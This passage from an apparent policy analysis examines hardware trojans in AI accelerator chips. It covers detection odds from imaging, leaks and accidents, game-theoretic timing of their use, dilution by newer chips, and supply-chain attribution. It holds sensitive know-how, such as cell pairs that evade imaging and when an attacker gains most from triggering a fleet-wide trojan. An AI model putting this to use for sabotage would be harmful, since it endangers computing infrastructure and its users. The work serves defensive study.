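| 28 nm | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were replaced cells on the newest chip. It also raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells, and dust and debris caused 161 of them. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, a single speck of dust on the 28-nanometre chip can hide a whole row of cells, and a clean room and a more suitable microscope would help. Examining a second chip would also help, because dust would land in different places but a change in the masks would appear in the same place on both chips.

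Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, re-examined the same images to find out whether poor image quality or the cells themselves caused the misses. They compared the positions of vias, the small vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and averaged up to 50 examples of each type of cell to remove noise. Their method missed none of the original changes and reduced false alarms on three of the four chips.

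They also found pairs of cells that do different jobs but look the same in these images: five at 28 nanometres, one each at 90 and 40, and none at 65. If an attacker swapped cells within one of those pairs, s would be essentially zero for this method. The result applies only to images of this type. More expensive imaging might separate the cells by showing differences in the silicon's chemical treatment, and electrical tests might reveal the altered function. Dorschel and colleagues recommend that designers of high-assurance chips identify the ambiguous pairs beforehand and avoid using them.

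#### Current accelerators

Today's accelerators are several generations beyond 28 nanometres. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, use a process from TSMC's 5-nanometre family. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and describe a major gap between research and industry. Manufacturers moved from flat transistors to fin-shaped ones around 2012, and around 2022 began adopting transistors whose gate surrounds the channel. The evidence on older chips isn't very solid either. Only 31 of the papers claimed to share data, software or other materials, and the reviewers could reproduce key results from seven.

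Specialist laboratories can get further than most academics. *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*, by DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues (2025), describes a way to strip a whole 10-nanometre chip layer by layer for examination under an electron microscope. They warn that chips at 10 nanometres and below are especially difficult because their structures and layers are so thin.

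X-rays can show a chip's interior without destroying the chip. In 2024, Tomas Aidukas and colleagues at Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute reached a resolution of 4 nanometres, fine enough to show single transistors in a commercial 7-nanometre chip. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that the image took 40 hours of data collection, which an upgraded X-ray source might in theory cut to one. But the image covered only a tiny volume. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues write in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) that such methods are still too slow for large-scale inspection.

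Resolution is no longer the main obstacle. *3D atomic-scale metrology of strain relaxation and roughness in Gate-All-Around transistors*, published in 2026, measures defects in prototype transistors almost atom by atom. The difficulty is covering a whole accelerator at useful detail. An H100 die measures 814 square millimetres, nearly 850 times the area that the Bochum team examined on its 28-nanometre chip. At the team's speed (all derived figures):

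- One electron microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph the cell layer of one H100.
- Forty microscopes would need about a month.
- The comparison would raise about 300,000 false alarms if they occurred as often per square millimetre as they did at 28 nanometres.

Finer features would need more detailed images, which take longer. X-ray imaging is slower still. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging with minimal data acquisition* describes a 12.5-hour scan of a 25-by-93-micrometre piece of a 16-nanometre chip. At that speed, one instrument would need about 500 years to scan an H100.

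A designer as rich as Nvidia, or a determined government, could afford forty electron microscopes, and inspectors could start with the areas where a trojan would do the most harm. Inspection is therefore limited partly by willingness to do it, and nobody has published a full comparison of a current accelerator with its design. The public evidence is consistent with any value from 0.2 to 0.8 for m, the chance that imaging can detect the change. The value should be towards the top of that range for added circuitry and towards the bottom for a swap between similar cells.

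Even comparing perfect images of a chip with its design file will not reveal a trojan if the attacker altered the design before it reached the foundry, because the silicon will match the file.

### Rivals, cloud operators and accidents

Competitors and commercial laboratories take chips apart to learn how others make them. In October 2024 it emerged that the Canadian firm TechInsights had found silicon made by TSMC in a Huawei accelerator, although US export rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. Such teardowns can reveal a chip's origin, materials and dimensions, but an outside laboratory doesn't have the designer's layout file, so it can't easily tell that a few cells among billions don't belong. Comparing an early chip with a later one would help only if the trojan was added partway through production.

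Cloud operators see far more of a chip's behaviour than any laboratory, and the supplier's engineers may cut open the failed chips that operators send back. An inactive trojan gives them nothing to investigate unless it has a flaw of its own. If the added circuitry slightly weakened the chip, returned units might fail at the same spot, and engineers looking for a manufacturing defect might find the trojan. The operators' records make discovery this way plausible, but there is no way to calculate how likely it is.

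The trojan might also go off by accident. *VeriChat* (Saha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration trojan that is triggered by three particular bytes in a row, and puts the odds of this at about six in 100 million per cycle. That is rare enough to escape routine tests, but a chip that received a billion random inputs a second would trigger the trojan about 60 times a second, and an accelerator fleet has millions of chips running for years.

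A careful attacker would expect accidental triggering and choose a much rarer condition, so accidents would mostly expose trojans whose designers had made mistakes. Someone would also have to recognise that a trojan had caused the failure. One failed GPU looks like any other, and operators replace thousands of them. They would be more likely to investigate if the same workload repeatedly caused chips to fail.

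### People who know about the trojan

A trojan can also come to light because someone talks. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes modelled how long a group can keep a secret. For a group of constant size, his formula is

L(t) = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

L(t) is the chance that the secret has leaked after t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is the chance that each person gives it away in a given year, on purpose or by accident. (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N people keep the secret for a year. For small groups, the chance of a leak is close to N × p × t, so doubling the number of people about doubles the risk.

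Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: the NSA surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and a scandal over flawed forensic evidence at the FBI. The NSA case gave the lowest value, about 4 in a million per person per year. The FBI case gave about 245 in a million, 60 times as high. The figures in the table are derived by applying both values to a trojan programme of an illustrative size.

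| People who know | Yearly chance of a leak, lowest p | Yearly chance of a leak, highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 11% |

Commenters on PubPeer, a site where scientists discuss published papers, pointed out that Grimes could base his model only on failed conspiracies, because nobody can count the successful ones. This makes p too high. His estimate for the NSA case makes p too low, because he used 30,000 people, roughly the agency's whole workforce, many of whom probably knew little about the programme. A mathematical error in the original version also allowed the chance that a secret had already leaked to fall as its keepers died, which is impossible. The journal published a correction that year.

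The commenters also cited Bletchley Park, where roughly 10,000 people worked on British codebreaking during the Second World War and kept the secret until the 1970s. Grimes's model can fit this example or contradict it, depending on which scandal he uses to estimate p. With his lowest p, a group that size has about a 30 per cent chance of staying silent for 30 years, but with his highest, the secret would probably have come out in a year or so. That range is a good reason not to trust the model's exact output.

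Its advice about size is still useful. A trojan programme needs engineers who understand the chip, people with access to the files or masks, and officials who approve and pay for the work. Recruits inside a foreign company may be less loyal than career intelligence officers, and those who were coerced may resent it. Foreign spies add a risk that Grimes did not model separately, and the Farewell case shows that one insider can be enough to expose a secret programme.

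### How long other hidden flaws lasted

No public record shows how long a foundry trojan in an accelerator stays hidden, so the closest evidence comes from other flaws and hidden functions. Four cases are useful, though some resemble a deliberate trojan more closely than others.

| Case | Deliberate? | Time hidden | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws in RAND's sample | No | 6.9 years on average | Other people found the flaw, or a change to the code removed it |
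| Backdoor in Fudan contactless cards | Yes, but its purpose is unknown | About 4 years in one model, up to 17 in older ones | A researcher tested the card's commands |
| Undocumented feature in Apple chips | Probably, as a test or debugging function | Nearly 5 years | Investigators caught attackers using it |
| Spectre | No | About 20 years | Researchers studied how processors run instructions ahead of time |

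The RAND sample is the only one large enough for statistics. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied more than 200 ways of exploiting zero-day vulnerabilities, software flaws unknown to the maker. The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average, which implies that about 14 per cent are lost each year if the risk is constant. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart also estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile within a year. These flaws were accidental and in software, which researchers can copy and examine much more cheaply than silicon.

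The Fudan case is the closest to a trojan. In 2024 Philippe Teuwen of the French security company Quarkslab reported a hidden key in the FM11RF08S, a chip for contactless access cards that Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics had released in 2020. Someone with the key and a few minutes near a card could recover the secrets needed to copy it. Teuwen found the hidden function by sending the card unusual commands, without having to photograph the silicon. Every chip of that model accepted the same key, so finding it once exposed them all. He then found another common key in older chips, some dating from 2007. Building in such a key is deliberate, but nobody outside the company has established whether it was meant for testing, spying or something else.

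The Apple feature came to light because attackers used it. In 2023 the security company Kaspersky noticed suspicious traffic from its own employees' iPhones and uncovered a spying campaign it named Operation Triangulation. The attackers had bypassed a memory protection by writing to hardware registers absent from public documentation. Chips with those registers had been on sale since 2018. Kaspersky's researchers thought the feature was probably meant for debugging or testing, or had been left in by mistake, and they didn't know how the attackers had learned of it. The case is evidence that such a function can stay unknown to the public for years, but we can't infer from it how soon someone would have found the feature if attackers had never used it.

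Spectre, disclosed in January 2018, was an unintended result of a technique that processor makers had used since the 1990s. Processors guess which instructions they will need next, and wrong guesses can leave traces that reveal secret data. Thousands of experts had worked with these designs for about two decades before several researchers independently found the problem within a short time. Discoveries can evidently cluster once people know where to look, so a constant yearly rate of discovery is a convenient simplification.

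All four sources have the same bias as Grimes's secrets. They include only the hidden flaws that somebody found, so the average time to discovery is probably longer than the record suggests. Access cards and phones are also cheap and common, while a data-centre GPU costs tens of thousands of dollars and few independent researchers can afford to damage one. Both suggest a lower discovery rate for accelerators. However, accelerator designers and governments have much larger budgets than a card researcher and much more to lose, which could raise that rate.

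### Whether AI tools raise the discovery rate

AI tools can now do some of the work of looking for trojans. *VeriChat*, a paper from the University of Florida, describes an assistant of the same name, which answers questions about hardware security and can run checking software on a design file. In the paper's demonstration, a user uploaded the design for a small encryption circuit. VeriChat flagged seven memory elements that the circuit shouldn't have needed, simulated the leak of a secret key, and on its third attempt obtained a formal proof that the leak was possible.

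The VeriChat demonstration provides little evidence about whether foundry trojans would be found. Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* points out that the team had planted the trojan itself, so an unknown attack would be a harder test. The circuit was also tiny compared with a GPU. More importantly, VeriChat examined a design file, and a trojan that a foundry later adds to the layout would not appear in the designer's file.

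VeriChat's headline score of 87.73 per cent is the share of factual claims in its answers to 40 questions that a human expert judged correct, so it doesn't measure trojan detection either. About one in eight of VeriChat's claims was wrong, though the next-best system scored more than 23 points lower. Other parts of the evaluation used AI models as judges. Saha and colleagues mainly used GPT-4o and GPT-5, both more than a year old by October 2026, so newer models might well do better.

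In *SALTY*, Mahfuz, Gaikwad and colleagues (2025) tested a more specialised tool, which reads a netlist (a list of a circuit's gates and connections) and classifies each wire as part of a trojan or not. Across 16 standard test circuits, it caught 98.47 per cent of the trojan wires and correctly cleared 98.14 per cent of the others. That accuracy is impressive for small circuits, but in an illustrative design with a billion wires, the same error rate would wrongly flag nearly 19 million. Mahfuz and colleagues also criticise several earlier detectors for training and testing on closely related circuits, which makes a tool look more accurate than it would be on an unfamiliar chip.

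SALTY could in principle examine a netlist recovered from real silicon, but someone would first have to image every relevant layer and reconstruct the circuit. AI helps with that task too, but Karadağ and colleagues report that many of the models need large amounts of labelled data and that a model trained on one chip often transfers poorly to another. Researchers have also studied the security of accelerators less than their importance would suggest. Islam, Tabassum and colleagues (2025), in *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, found no standard platform for checking their security and little work on TPUs.

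AI is most likely to raise the discovery rate where skilled labour is the main constraint. It could sort through 300,000 false alarms, look for patterns in failure logs, or continuously try unusual commands on a chip. It can't make a microscope scan faster or distinguish two cells that look identical in the image. The public results support a moderate increase in the discovery rate for trojans inserted during design and a smaller one for those inserted at the foundry.

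### A range for the yearly rate

As a working estimate, a fleet-wide trojan in a major accelerator has a 2 to 15 per cent chance of being found each year. The low end applies to a small, disciplined group and a change that current imaging can barely detect. That figure is higher than the leak model's for 50 people because it also allows for inspection, accidents and foreign spies. The high end is close to the average loss rate in RAND's sample and would apply to a larger group or more active inspectors.

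If the attacker waits four years without using the trojan, the total chance of discovery is about 8 per cent at the low rate and 48 per cent at the high one (derived figures). This total is d in the balance of gains and losses. A higher rate also gives the attacker more reason to use the trojan early. Even if the trojan is found, it may be unclear who planted it.

The basis for this range is very weak. It is a judgement informed by software flaws, access cards, phones and old scandals, rather than a calculation from data on accelerators. The true rate could be below 1 per cent if nobody compares production chips with their designs, or above 50 per cent in the first year if the designer routinely images samples from each product line with a method that can detect the change. Most of that difference depends on decisions by a handful of companies and governments, which rarely publish what they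 inspect.

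## When a one-time capability is worth using

A state that has planted a trojan has to keep deciding whether to use it now or save it for something more important. If it uses the trojan, the victims will probably notice and take countermeasures. If it waits, someone may find the trojan first, or the chips may become obsolete. In *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev built a small mathematical model of this choice. They designed it for software attacks, but it suits any secret capability that an attacker may lose by using it.

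### The threshold model

Each year the attacker sees the stakes, s, meaning what it would gain by using the capability that year. It doesn't know what the stakes will be in later years, only how likely each level is. It therefore chooses a threshold, T, and uses the capability in any year when s is at least T. The model needs five more quantities:

- Pr(s≥T) is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year.
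- G(T) is the average gain in the years when they do.
- The discount rate, w, is what a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain today. Axelrod and Iliev use 0.9.
- Persistence, P, is the chance that the capability still works next year if the attacker doesn't use it now.
- Stealth, S, is the chance that it still works next year if the attacker does use it now.

V is the value of holding the capability, counting all its possible future uses. (In the balance of gains and losses, V meant the gain from using the trojan, which is s here.)

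In a year when the attacker uses the capability, it gains G(T) on average and has a chance S of still holding something worth V next year, which makes G(T) + wSV. In a year when it waits, it has only wPV. Weighting the two by their probabilities gives

V = Pr(s≥T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s≥T)] × wPV

and solving for V gives

V = Pr(s≥T) · G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s≥T) · w · (P − S)]

The numerator is the average gain per year for as long as the capability lasts. The denominator covers the ways the capability loses value. The term 1 − wP is the yearly loss from holding it, through discounting and the risk that it stops working. The other term is the extra loss from using it, which grows with how often the attacker uses it and how much each use lowers its odds of survival.

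The attacker should therefore act whenever today's stakes exceed w(P − S)V, the future value it would give up by acting. This rule explains Axelrod and Iliev's main finding, that it is better to wait when stealth is low, persistence is high, and the largest stakes are rare but much higher than usual.

In the simplest example, the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. If using the capability halves its chance of survival, raising persistence (P) from 0.1 to 1 moves the best threshold for use from 1 to 4. If P stays at 0.8, raising stealth (S) from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1. Although both make a capability more valuable, greater persistence favors waiting for higher stakes, while greater stealth favors using it sooner.

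### Stuxnet and the rare-earth embargo

Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel. The worm infected the control system of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and temporarily disabled about 1,000 of 5,000 centrifuges.

They judge that Stuxnet had low persistence because it relied on four zero-day flaws, and fixing one of them could have disabled part of the attack. Suppose, for illustration, that each flaw had a 90 per cent chance of staying secret for a year. The chance of all four staying secret would be only 66 per cent. Stuxnet's stealth was good. It sped up centrifuges in short bursts that damaged them without destroying them at once, hid the changes from the control panel, and went undetected for 17 months. The stakes were also high, because a delay was worth much more before Iran could build a weapon than afterwards.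 All this favoured using Stuxnet early, as apparently happened.

Axelrod and Iliev estimate that Stuxnet delayed Iran by about six months. They also point out that it broke a precedent against industrial sabotage by computer and alerted the operators of critical infrastructure elsewhere to the danger. The attackers may not have weighed these consequences properly, because they probably didn't expect the code to escape from Natanz.

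China's rare-earth embargo of 2010 is a closer parallel to a fleet-wide trojan, because it exploited dependence on one supplier. China controlled 97 per cent of the world's rare-earth exports, which electronics and car makers need. When Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that September, China abruptly halted exports. Japan released him within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China used the capability too early, over a fairly minor dispute, given its high persistence and low stealth.

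Later events make that verdict less certain. In April 2025 China restricted exports of seven rare earths, and some foreign carmakers had to halt production. Foreign buyers still depended on China after fifteen years of warning. Customers may therefore be slower to leave a dominant supplier than that verdict implies, which would make S higher than it looks just after an attack.

These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because Axelrod and Iliev inferred persistence, stealth and stakes from the same events the model was supposed to explain. Where the timing didn't fit, they concluded that the government had made a mistake. The model is more useful as advice to an attacker than as a forecast of what governments do.

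### A trojan that use always reveals

Suppose that using the trojan always reveals it and ends its usefulness, so S = 0. Let w be 0.9, and let the stakes each year be equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. These inputs are illustrative, and the values in the table all follow from them.

| Threshold T | V at P = 0.5 | V at P = 0.9 | V at P = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 11.2 | 11.9 | 12.1 |
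| 4 | 11.8 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| 8 | **12.0** | 15.7 | 16.6 |
| 16 | 11.4 | **17.4** | 19.1 |
| 32 | 8.5 | 16.4 | **19.6** |

For example, with a threshold of 16, the attacker acts in a third of years and gains 24 on average when it does, so the numerator is 24 / 3 = 8. At P = 0.9, the denominator is 0.19 + 0.27 = 0.46, so the entry is 8 / 0.46 = 17.4.

The best threshold rises from 8 to 16 when P passes about 0.67, and from 16 to 32 when P passes about 0.95. A yearly discovery rate of 2 to 15 per cent puts P between 0.85 and 0.98, so over most of that range the attacker should act at 16 or above, and wait for 32 only if the trojan is very well hidden. Even at P = 0.97, waiting for 32 is only about 2 per cent better than acting at 16.

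A state with a well-hidden trojan should therefore ignore ordinary disputes and wait for a war or something nearly as serious. A lack of attacks in peacetime should not reassure defenders much, because an attacker following this policy would not use the trojan before such a crisis. Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging one's own vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low.

#### When the war is unlikely

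In the example, the highest stakes come up once every six years on average. A war over Taiwan is probably much less likely than that. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of such a war is 2 per cent and that the state would use the trojan only in that war. If the chips never went out of date, the probability that the state would eventually use the trojan would be about 40 per cent at P = 0.97 and about 17 per cent at P = 0.9. Otherwise, it would lose the trojan before using it.

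Because chips go out of date, a trojan may be useful for only four years. In that case, the chance of using it (q) is about 7 per cent at either level of persistence, while the chance of losing it to discovery is 11 per cent at P = 0.97 and 33 per cent at P = 0.9. Discovery is one and a half to five times as likely as use. At a q of 7 per cent, the gain from using the trojan must be about 14 times the cost of implanting it just to cover that cost, before counting any losses from discovery. These results depend heavily on the chance of war. If that were 5 per cent a year, q would rise to about 18 per cent at the higher persistence.

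#### Penalties for discovery and for use

Axelrod and Iliev assume that a state whose capability is discovered loses it but faces no further penalty. A state caught with a trojan in the world's AI chips would face one, which makes holding the trojan riskier and favours using it earlier. If the penalty is 50 in the same units as the stakes (again illustrative), the best threshold at P = 0.9 falls from 16 to 8, and V falls from 17.4 to 11.9.

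Penalties after use have the opposite effect. Blowback and retaliation reduce the gain from every attack, so small gains turn into losses. If each use carries a penalty of 10 and discovery carries no extra penalty, the best threshold at P = 0.9 rises to 32 and V falls to 11.3. In both cases the trojan is worth about a third less than in the basic model, though the best timing differs.

### How silicon differs from software

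Software attacks tend to stop working because the victim repairs the flaw. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* disputes the common claim that such weapons work only once. The victim has to detect the attack, find the flaw, analyse the weapon, and create and install a patch, and the attacker can strike again before the patch is in place.

With silicon that interval could be much longer, because no patch removes the altered circuit and replacing a whole fleet takes many months. A trojan may even remain usable after it is discovered. If a laboratory announced that it had found one, most of the affected chips would still be running a week later, and the attacker would have to decide quickly whether to use the trojan before owners reacted. Discovery could therefore provoke the attack that the inspectors hoped to prevent, especially during a crisis.

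Victims can still protect themselves without a patch by isolating the affected machines, blocking whatever input sets off the trojan, or moving their most important work to other chips. The attacker cannot update a foundry trojan when the target changes its defences, as it could a software weapon, so the trojan has to work against whatever networks and precautions exist several years after the chip was designed. A small change in how data centres handle their inputs might disable it without anyone knowing it was there.

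S therefore depends on the payload. It is close to zero for a kill switch that destroys the chips, since the switch can't be used on them again. It may be higher for a payload that stops machines temporarily, if owners can't find or block the trigger. At P = 0.97, raising S from 0 to 0.3 lowers the best threshold from 32 to 16 and raises V from 19.6 to 24.4 (derived figures). Theft and subtle sabotage could have the highest S, because the victim may not notice them for a long time. Under the model, the best policy is then to start early and continue, which is how Axelrod and Iliev explain China's routine cyber espionage. A state might save a kill switch for a war, but it would have little reason to leave a well-hidden spying function unused.

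In *A Matter of Time* (2018), the political scientist Max Smeets calls cyberweapons transitory because their ability to cause harm is temporary. He argues that how long it lasts depends on who the attacker and the defender are, as well as on the type of flaw, access and payload. The same trojan would have a higher P against a designer that never compares its chips with the layout than against one that does so routinely.

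Smeets also argues that the short life of cyberweapons benefits great powers and requires funding them differently from conventional weapons. Both points seem to apply to trojans. A state that wants a lasting capability in AI chips has to pay for a permanent programme to get trojans into successive chip generations, and few states could afford that or keep it secret.

### Dilution by newer chips

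Even a perfectly hidden trojan loses value as more clean chips are installed. If total computing power triples each year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2025, a single generation of trojaned chips that initially supplies all of it will supply a third after one year and a ninth after two.

The current rate is somewhat lower. Epoch AI estimates that new capacity doubles every nine months, which is growth of about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. When growth is steady, the total capacity in service grows at the same rate as new capacity, and a separate Epoch AI estimate puts growth in the total at 2.6-fold in a year. The shares in the table are calculated from the growth rates.

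| Growth in total computing per year | Share covered after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (2025) | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| 2.5-fold (current rate) | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 2-fold (illustrative slowdown) | 50% | 25% | 13% |

Epoch AI notes that with growth this fast, the last two years of shipments would make up most of the total even if chips lasted forever. Retiring old chips therefore adds little to the share held by recent ones.

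The table assumes all new chips are clean from the first day, but a product line takes years to reach its peak. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 39,000 Nvidia H100s and closely related H200s sold by the end of 2022, 930,000 by the end of 2023 and 3.6 million by the end of 2024. These chips were still on sale in late 2025, after the newer Blackwell design had taken over most of the market. An older Epoch AI analysis, which used growth of 2.3-fold a year, found that a generation's share of the total computing power of Nvidia chips typically falls below half about four years after its introduction.

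So an attacker has good reason to wait while the altered chips are still spreading. Its best opportunity is probably around the time clean chips take over production, when the dilution in the table begins, but a state can't arrange for its war to start then.

The model can include dilution if the gain from an attack is proportional to the share of computing it affects. Each year of waiting then cuts the potential gain to 40 per cent of what it was, which is equivalent to multiplying P by 0.4, so a trojan with a P of 0.97 behaves like one with a P of about 0.39. In the worked case, the best threshold falls from 32 to 4, with 8 almost as good, and V falls from 19.6 to 11.3. Waiting for a war is then the wrong policy, however well hidden the trojan is.

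Assuming that gains are proportional to the share of chips carrying the trojan overstates the value of a kill switch, which falls faster than coverage does. The same assumption understates the value of theft, because the attacker needs only one copy of the model weights.

The attacker could keep its coverage by altering every new generation, but each one would add a chance of discovery, and a discovery in one would lead people to search the others. If three generations are in service and each has an independent 2 to 15 per cent chance of discovery per year, the programme's P is between 0.94 and 0.61. The real figure could be lower, since the same people and methods would probably be involved each time and one defector could expose them all.

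### Where the model's assumptions fail

Axelrod and Iliev assume that the attacker knows the current stakes and the odds of each level of stakes in the future. A government in a crisis rarely knows either. It may not know whether a blockade will become a war, and using a trojan in the first week could start the war it was meant to help win. A tense year also makes war more likely the next year. Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that they left this effect out and that it would matter over short periods. An attacker that sees a crisis growing has more reason to wait than the model implies, as long as the trojan is likely to survive until the peak.

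They also assume a single decision-maker. In practice an intelligence agency may want to protect a source while the armed forces want to use it, and political leaders may want a quick, visible success. Iran's 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco is a likely example of the political motive. It spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company cleaned up within four days. Mistakes in the code suggested haste, and Axelrod and Iliev presume that Iran wanted to show audiences at home and abroad that it was not passive. Several states might also have hidden functions in the same chips. If one attacked, the inspections that followed could expose the others' functions, so each state would have a reason to use its own first.

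The assumption that the target does nothing is hardest to defend for a trojan meant for war. In the model, P is the same in quiet years and tense ones. A real government would tighten its defences as a crisis grew, by disconnecting important machines, inspecting more chips or setting aside a reserve from another supplier. Suppose, for illustration, that these precautions made the trojan fail half the time when the stakes were 32. Using it then would be worth only 16 on average, and at P = 0.97 the attacker should act at stakes of 16 as well as 32. Preparing well for the worst crisis therefore makes the trojan less valuable, but it also gives the attacker a reason to strike earlier, in a less serious crisis.

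## Who would be blamed for a trojan found in a chip

An attacker loses its trojan when the trojan is discovered, but it faces a further penalty only if someone connects the altered circuit to the government behind it. In the balance of gains and losses, ad is the chance of blame after discovery and au is the chance of blame after use. Both depend on whether engineers can establish at what stage the chip was altered, and on which state, if any, governments then decide was responsible.

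### Tracing the change back through the supply chain

Investigators would first check how far the trojan has spread by examining the same spot on chips from different dates, plants and buyers. If the change appears only after a certain revision of the masks, they can date the tampering. If it also appears in another designer's products, the cause is probably something the two companies share, such as the foundry, a licensed circuit block or a design tool. Investigators would not need to image a whole accelerator for these checks, because they would already know where the trojan is.

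Inspectors often compare a suspect chip with a "golden chip", one they know to be free of tampering, as *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) explains. If every chip in a product line carries the trojan, the line contains no golden chip. Investigators then have to work from the designer's files, starting with the layout and going back to the source code, where engineers first describe what the chip should do.

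| Step | Comparison | A mismatch points to | What the comparison cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Silicon with the layout file sent to the foundry | Mask-making or fabrication | Whether the file was clean to begin with |
| 2 | Layout with the netlist, the list of gates and wires | Layout software, or the staff who used it | Whether a person or compromised software made the change |
| 3 | Netlist with the source code | The software that turns code into gates, or staff with access to the netlist | Whether the source code was clean |
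| 4 | Source code and licensed blocks with the specification | The designer's engineers or the vendor of the block | Whether the extra function was for spying or for testing |
| 5 | Contents of the package with the assembly drawings | The packager, if there is an extra die or altered interconnect | Whether a part arrived already altered |

The first step is not clear-cut, because silicon never matches its layout file exactly. The foundry's software adjusts shapes so that they print correctly and adds harmless filler. To distinguish these changes from tampering, investigators need the foundry's records, but the foundry is a suspect. The masks provide further evidence. If a mask has the altered pattern, someone tampered with the mask or the data behind it. If the pattern appears only in the chips, someone interfered during fabrication.

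The designer also has to prove which file it sent. At handover, the designer and the foundry can both record a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Without one, a mismatch between the chip and the designer's archived file might mean that the foundry tampered with the chip, or that someone at the designer later swapped the file.

A match between the layout file and the silicon does not completely clear the foundry either. Foundries supply designers with libraries of ready-made cells, and a change hidden in a library could appear in both.

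Designers normally do steps 2 and 3 before they send the design to the foundry. A mismatch found later means that someone changed a file after the last check or that the check failed. Some differences are innocent, since engineers add test circuits after writing the source code. The three vendors that dominate design software sell tools for both building and checking circuits, so investigators should repeat the checks with a different vendor's software.

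If all the files match, the trojan was in the source code or a licensed block from the start. The designer's records show which account added each piece of code, although an intruder may have stolen the account. Licensed blocks are harder to check because vendors often supply them encrypted or as finished layout. The designer then has no source code to examine and needs the vendor's help.

Packaging is the easiest stage to inspect, so investigators might begin there. They would count the pieces of silicon and compare the wiring between them with the drawings. An extra die would be strong evidence of tampering after fabrication. But TSMC both makes and packages many accelerators, so finding one might not shift suspicion to another company. The memory stacks come from other manufacturers, which would need to check their own records.

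With a complete set of comparisons, investigators can identify the stage and company where the trojan was added, and perhaps the people who had access. They cannot tell from the comparisons whether any of those people worked for a state, or for which one. An engineer who altered a mask in Taiwan might have acted for Beijing, Washington or Taipei. Intelligence services sometimes recruit people while pretending to represent another country, so even an engineer who confessed could name the wrong government.

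### The ProASIC3 case

The hidden way into the ProASIC3, the reprogrammable chip that Cambridge researchers examined, shows how people can assign blame before they have enough evidence. Actel, an American company that later became part of Microsemi, designed the chip. Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, reported that they had extracted a secret key by analysing faint signals that leaked from the chip as it worked. Anyone with the key could turn off the chip's security, read its configuration or permanently damage it.

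A draft became public by accident on 28 May 2012. Blogs soon claimed that the researchers had caught Chinese manufacturers putting backdoors in American chips. Skorobogatov denied in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that the researchers had ever said so.

The claim did have some basis in the researchers' own words. In an earlier letter to government bodies, which Skorobogatov reproduces on the same page, they called the ProASIC3 an American military chip "manufactured in China" and wrote that the backdoor was "inserted by the manufacturer". They also mentioned British officials' fears of Chinese cyber attacks and asked for more funding. Schneier (2012) quoted that passage to a wide audience in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*. Readers could easily take "the manufacturer" to mean a Chinese factory, but it could equally have meant Actel.

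In the abstract of the final paper, Skorobogatov and Woods added that they had found the backdoor among extra functions of JTAG, a standard interface for testing and debugging chips. Skorobogatov writes that Microsemi reviewed the findings with them and confirmed that the backdoor was the factory test interface. A chip's designer normally designs its test interface too, so this explanation removes most of the reason to suspect a foreign factory.

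Some doubt remains because the public has only Skorobogatov's word for what Microsemi confirmed in that review, and a company in its position would prefer an innocent explanation. A test function can also give a spy as much access as a deliberate backdoor. But the accusation against China depended on an outsider having added the function. Comparing the silicon with Actel's layout file could have tested that directly, whereas analysing a chip's signals can show that a function exists but not who added it.

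### From a stage to a state

Political attribution draws on different evidence. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides the investigation of computer intrusions into three levels. Technical investigators ask how the attack worked, operational analysts ask what kind of attacker it required, and political leaders ask who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from one level to the next, because physical evidence can answer a narrow technical question but seldom reveals a motive. Engineers might be almost certain that a chip was altered during fabrication but have very little idea who ordered the change.

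Knowing the stage at which a trojan was inserted helps to rank the suspects. Suppose investigators start out thinking China three times as likely as the United States to have planted it. They also believe that a Chinese operation would go through the foundry 60 per cent of the time and an American one 20 per cent, with the rest entering during design (all figures are illustrative). If they find that the trojan was inserted at the foundry, China becomes nine times as likely as the United States to be responsible. If it was inserted during design, China is only one and a half times as likely. Had the investigators started out thinking the two states equally likely, a foundry insertion would make China three times as likely as the United States, and a design insertion would make the United States twice as likely as China. The conclusion therefore depends as much on the starting assumption as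 on the engineering result.

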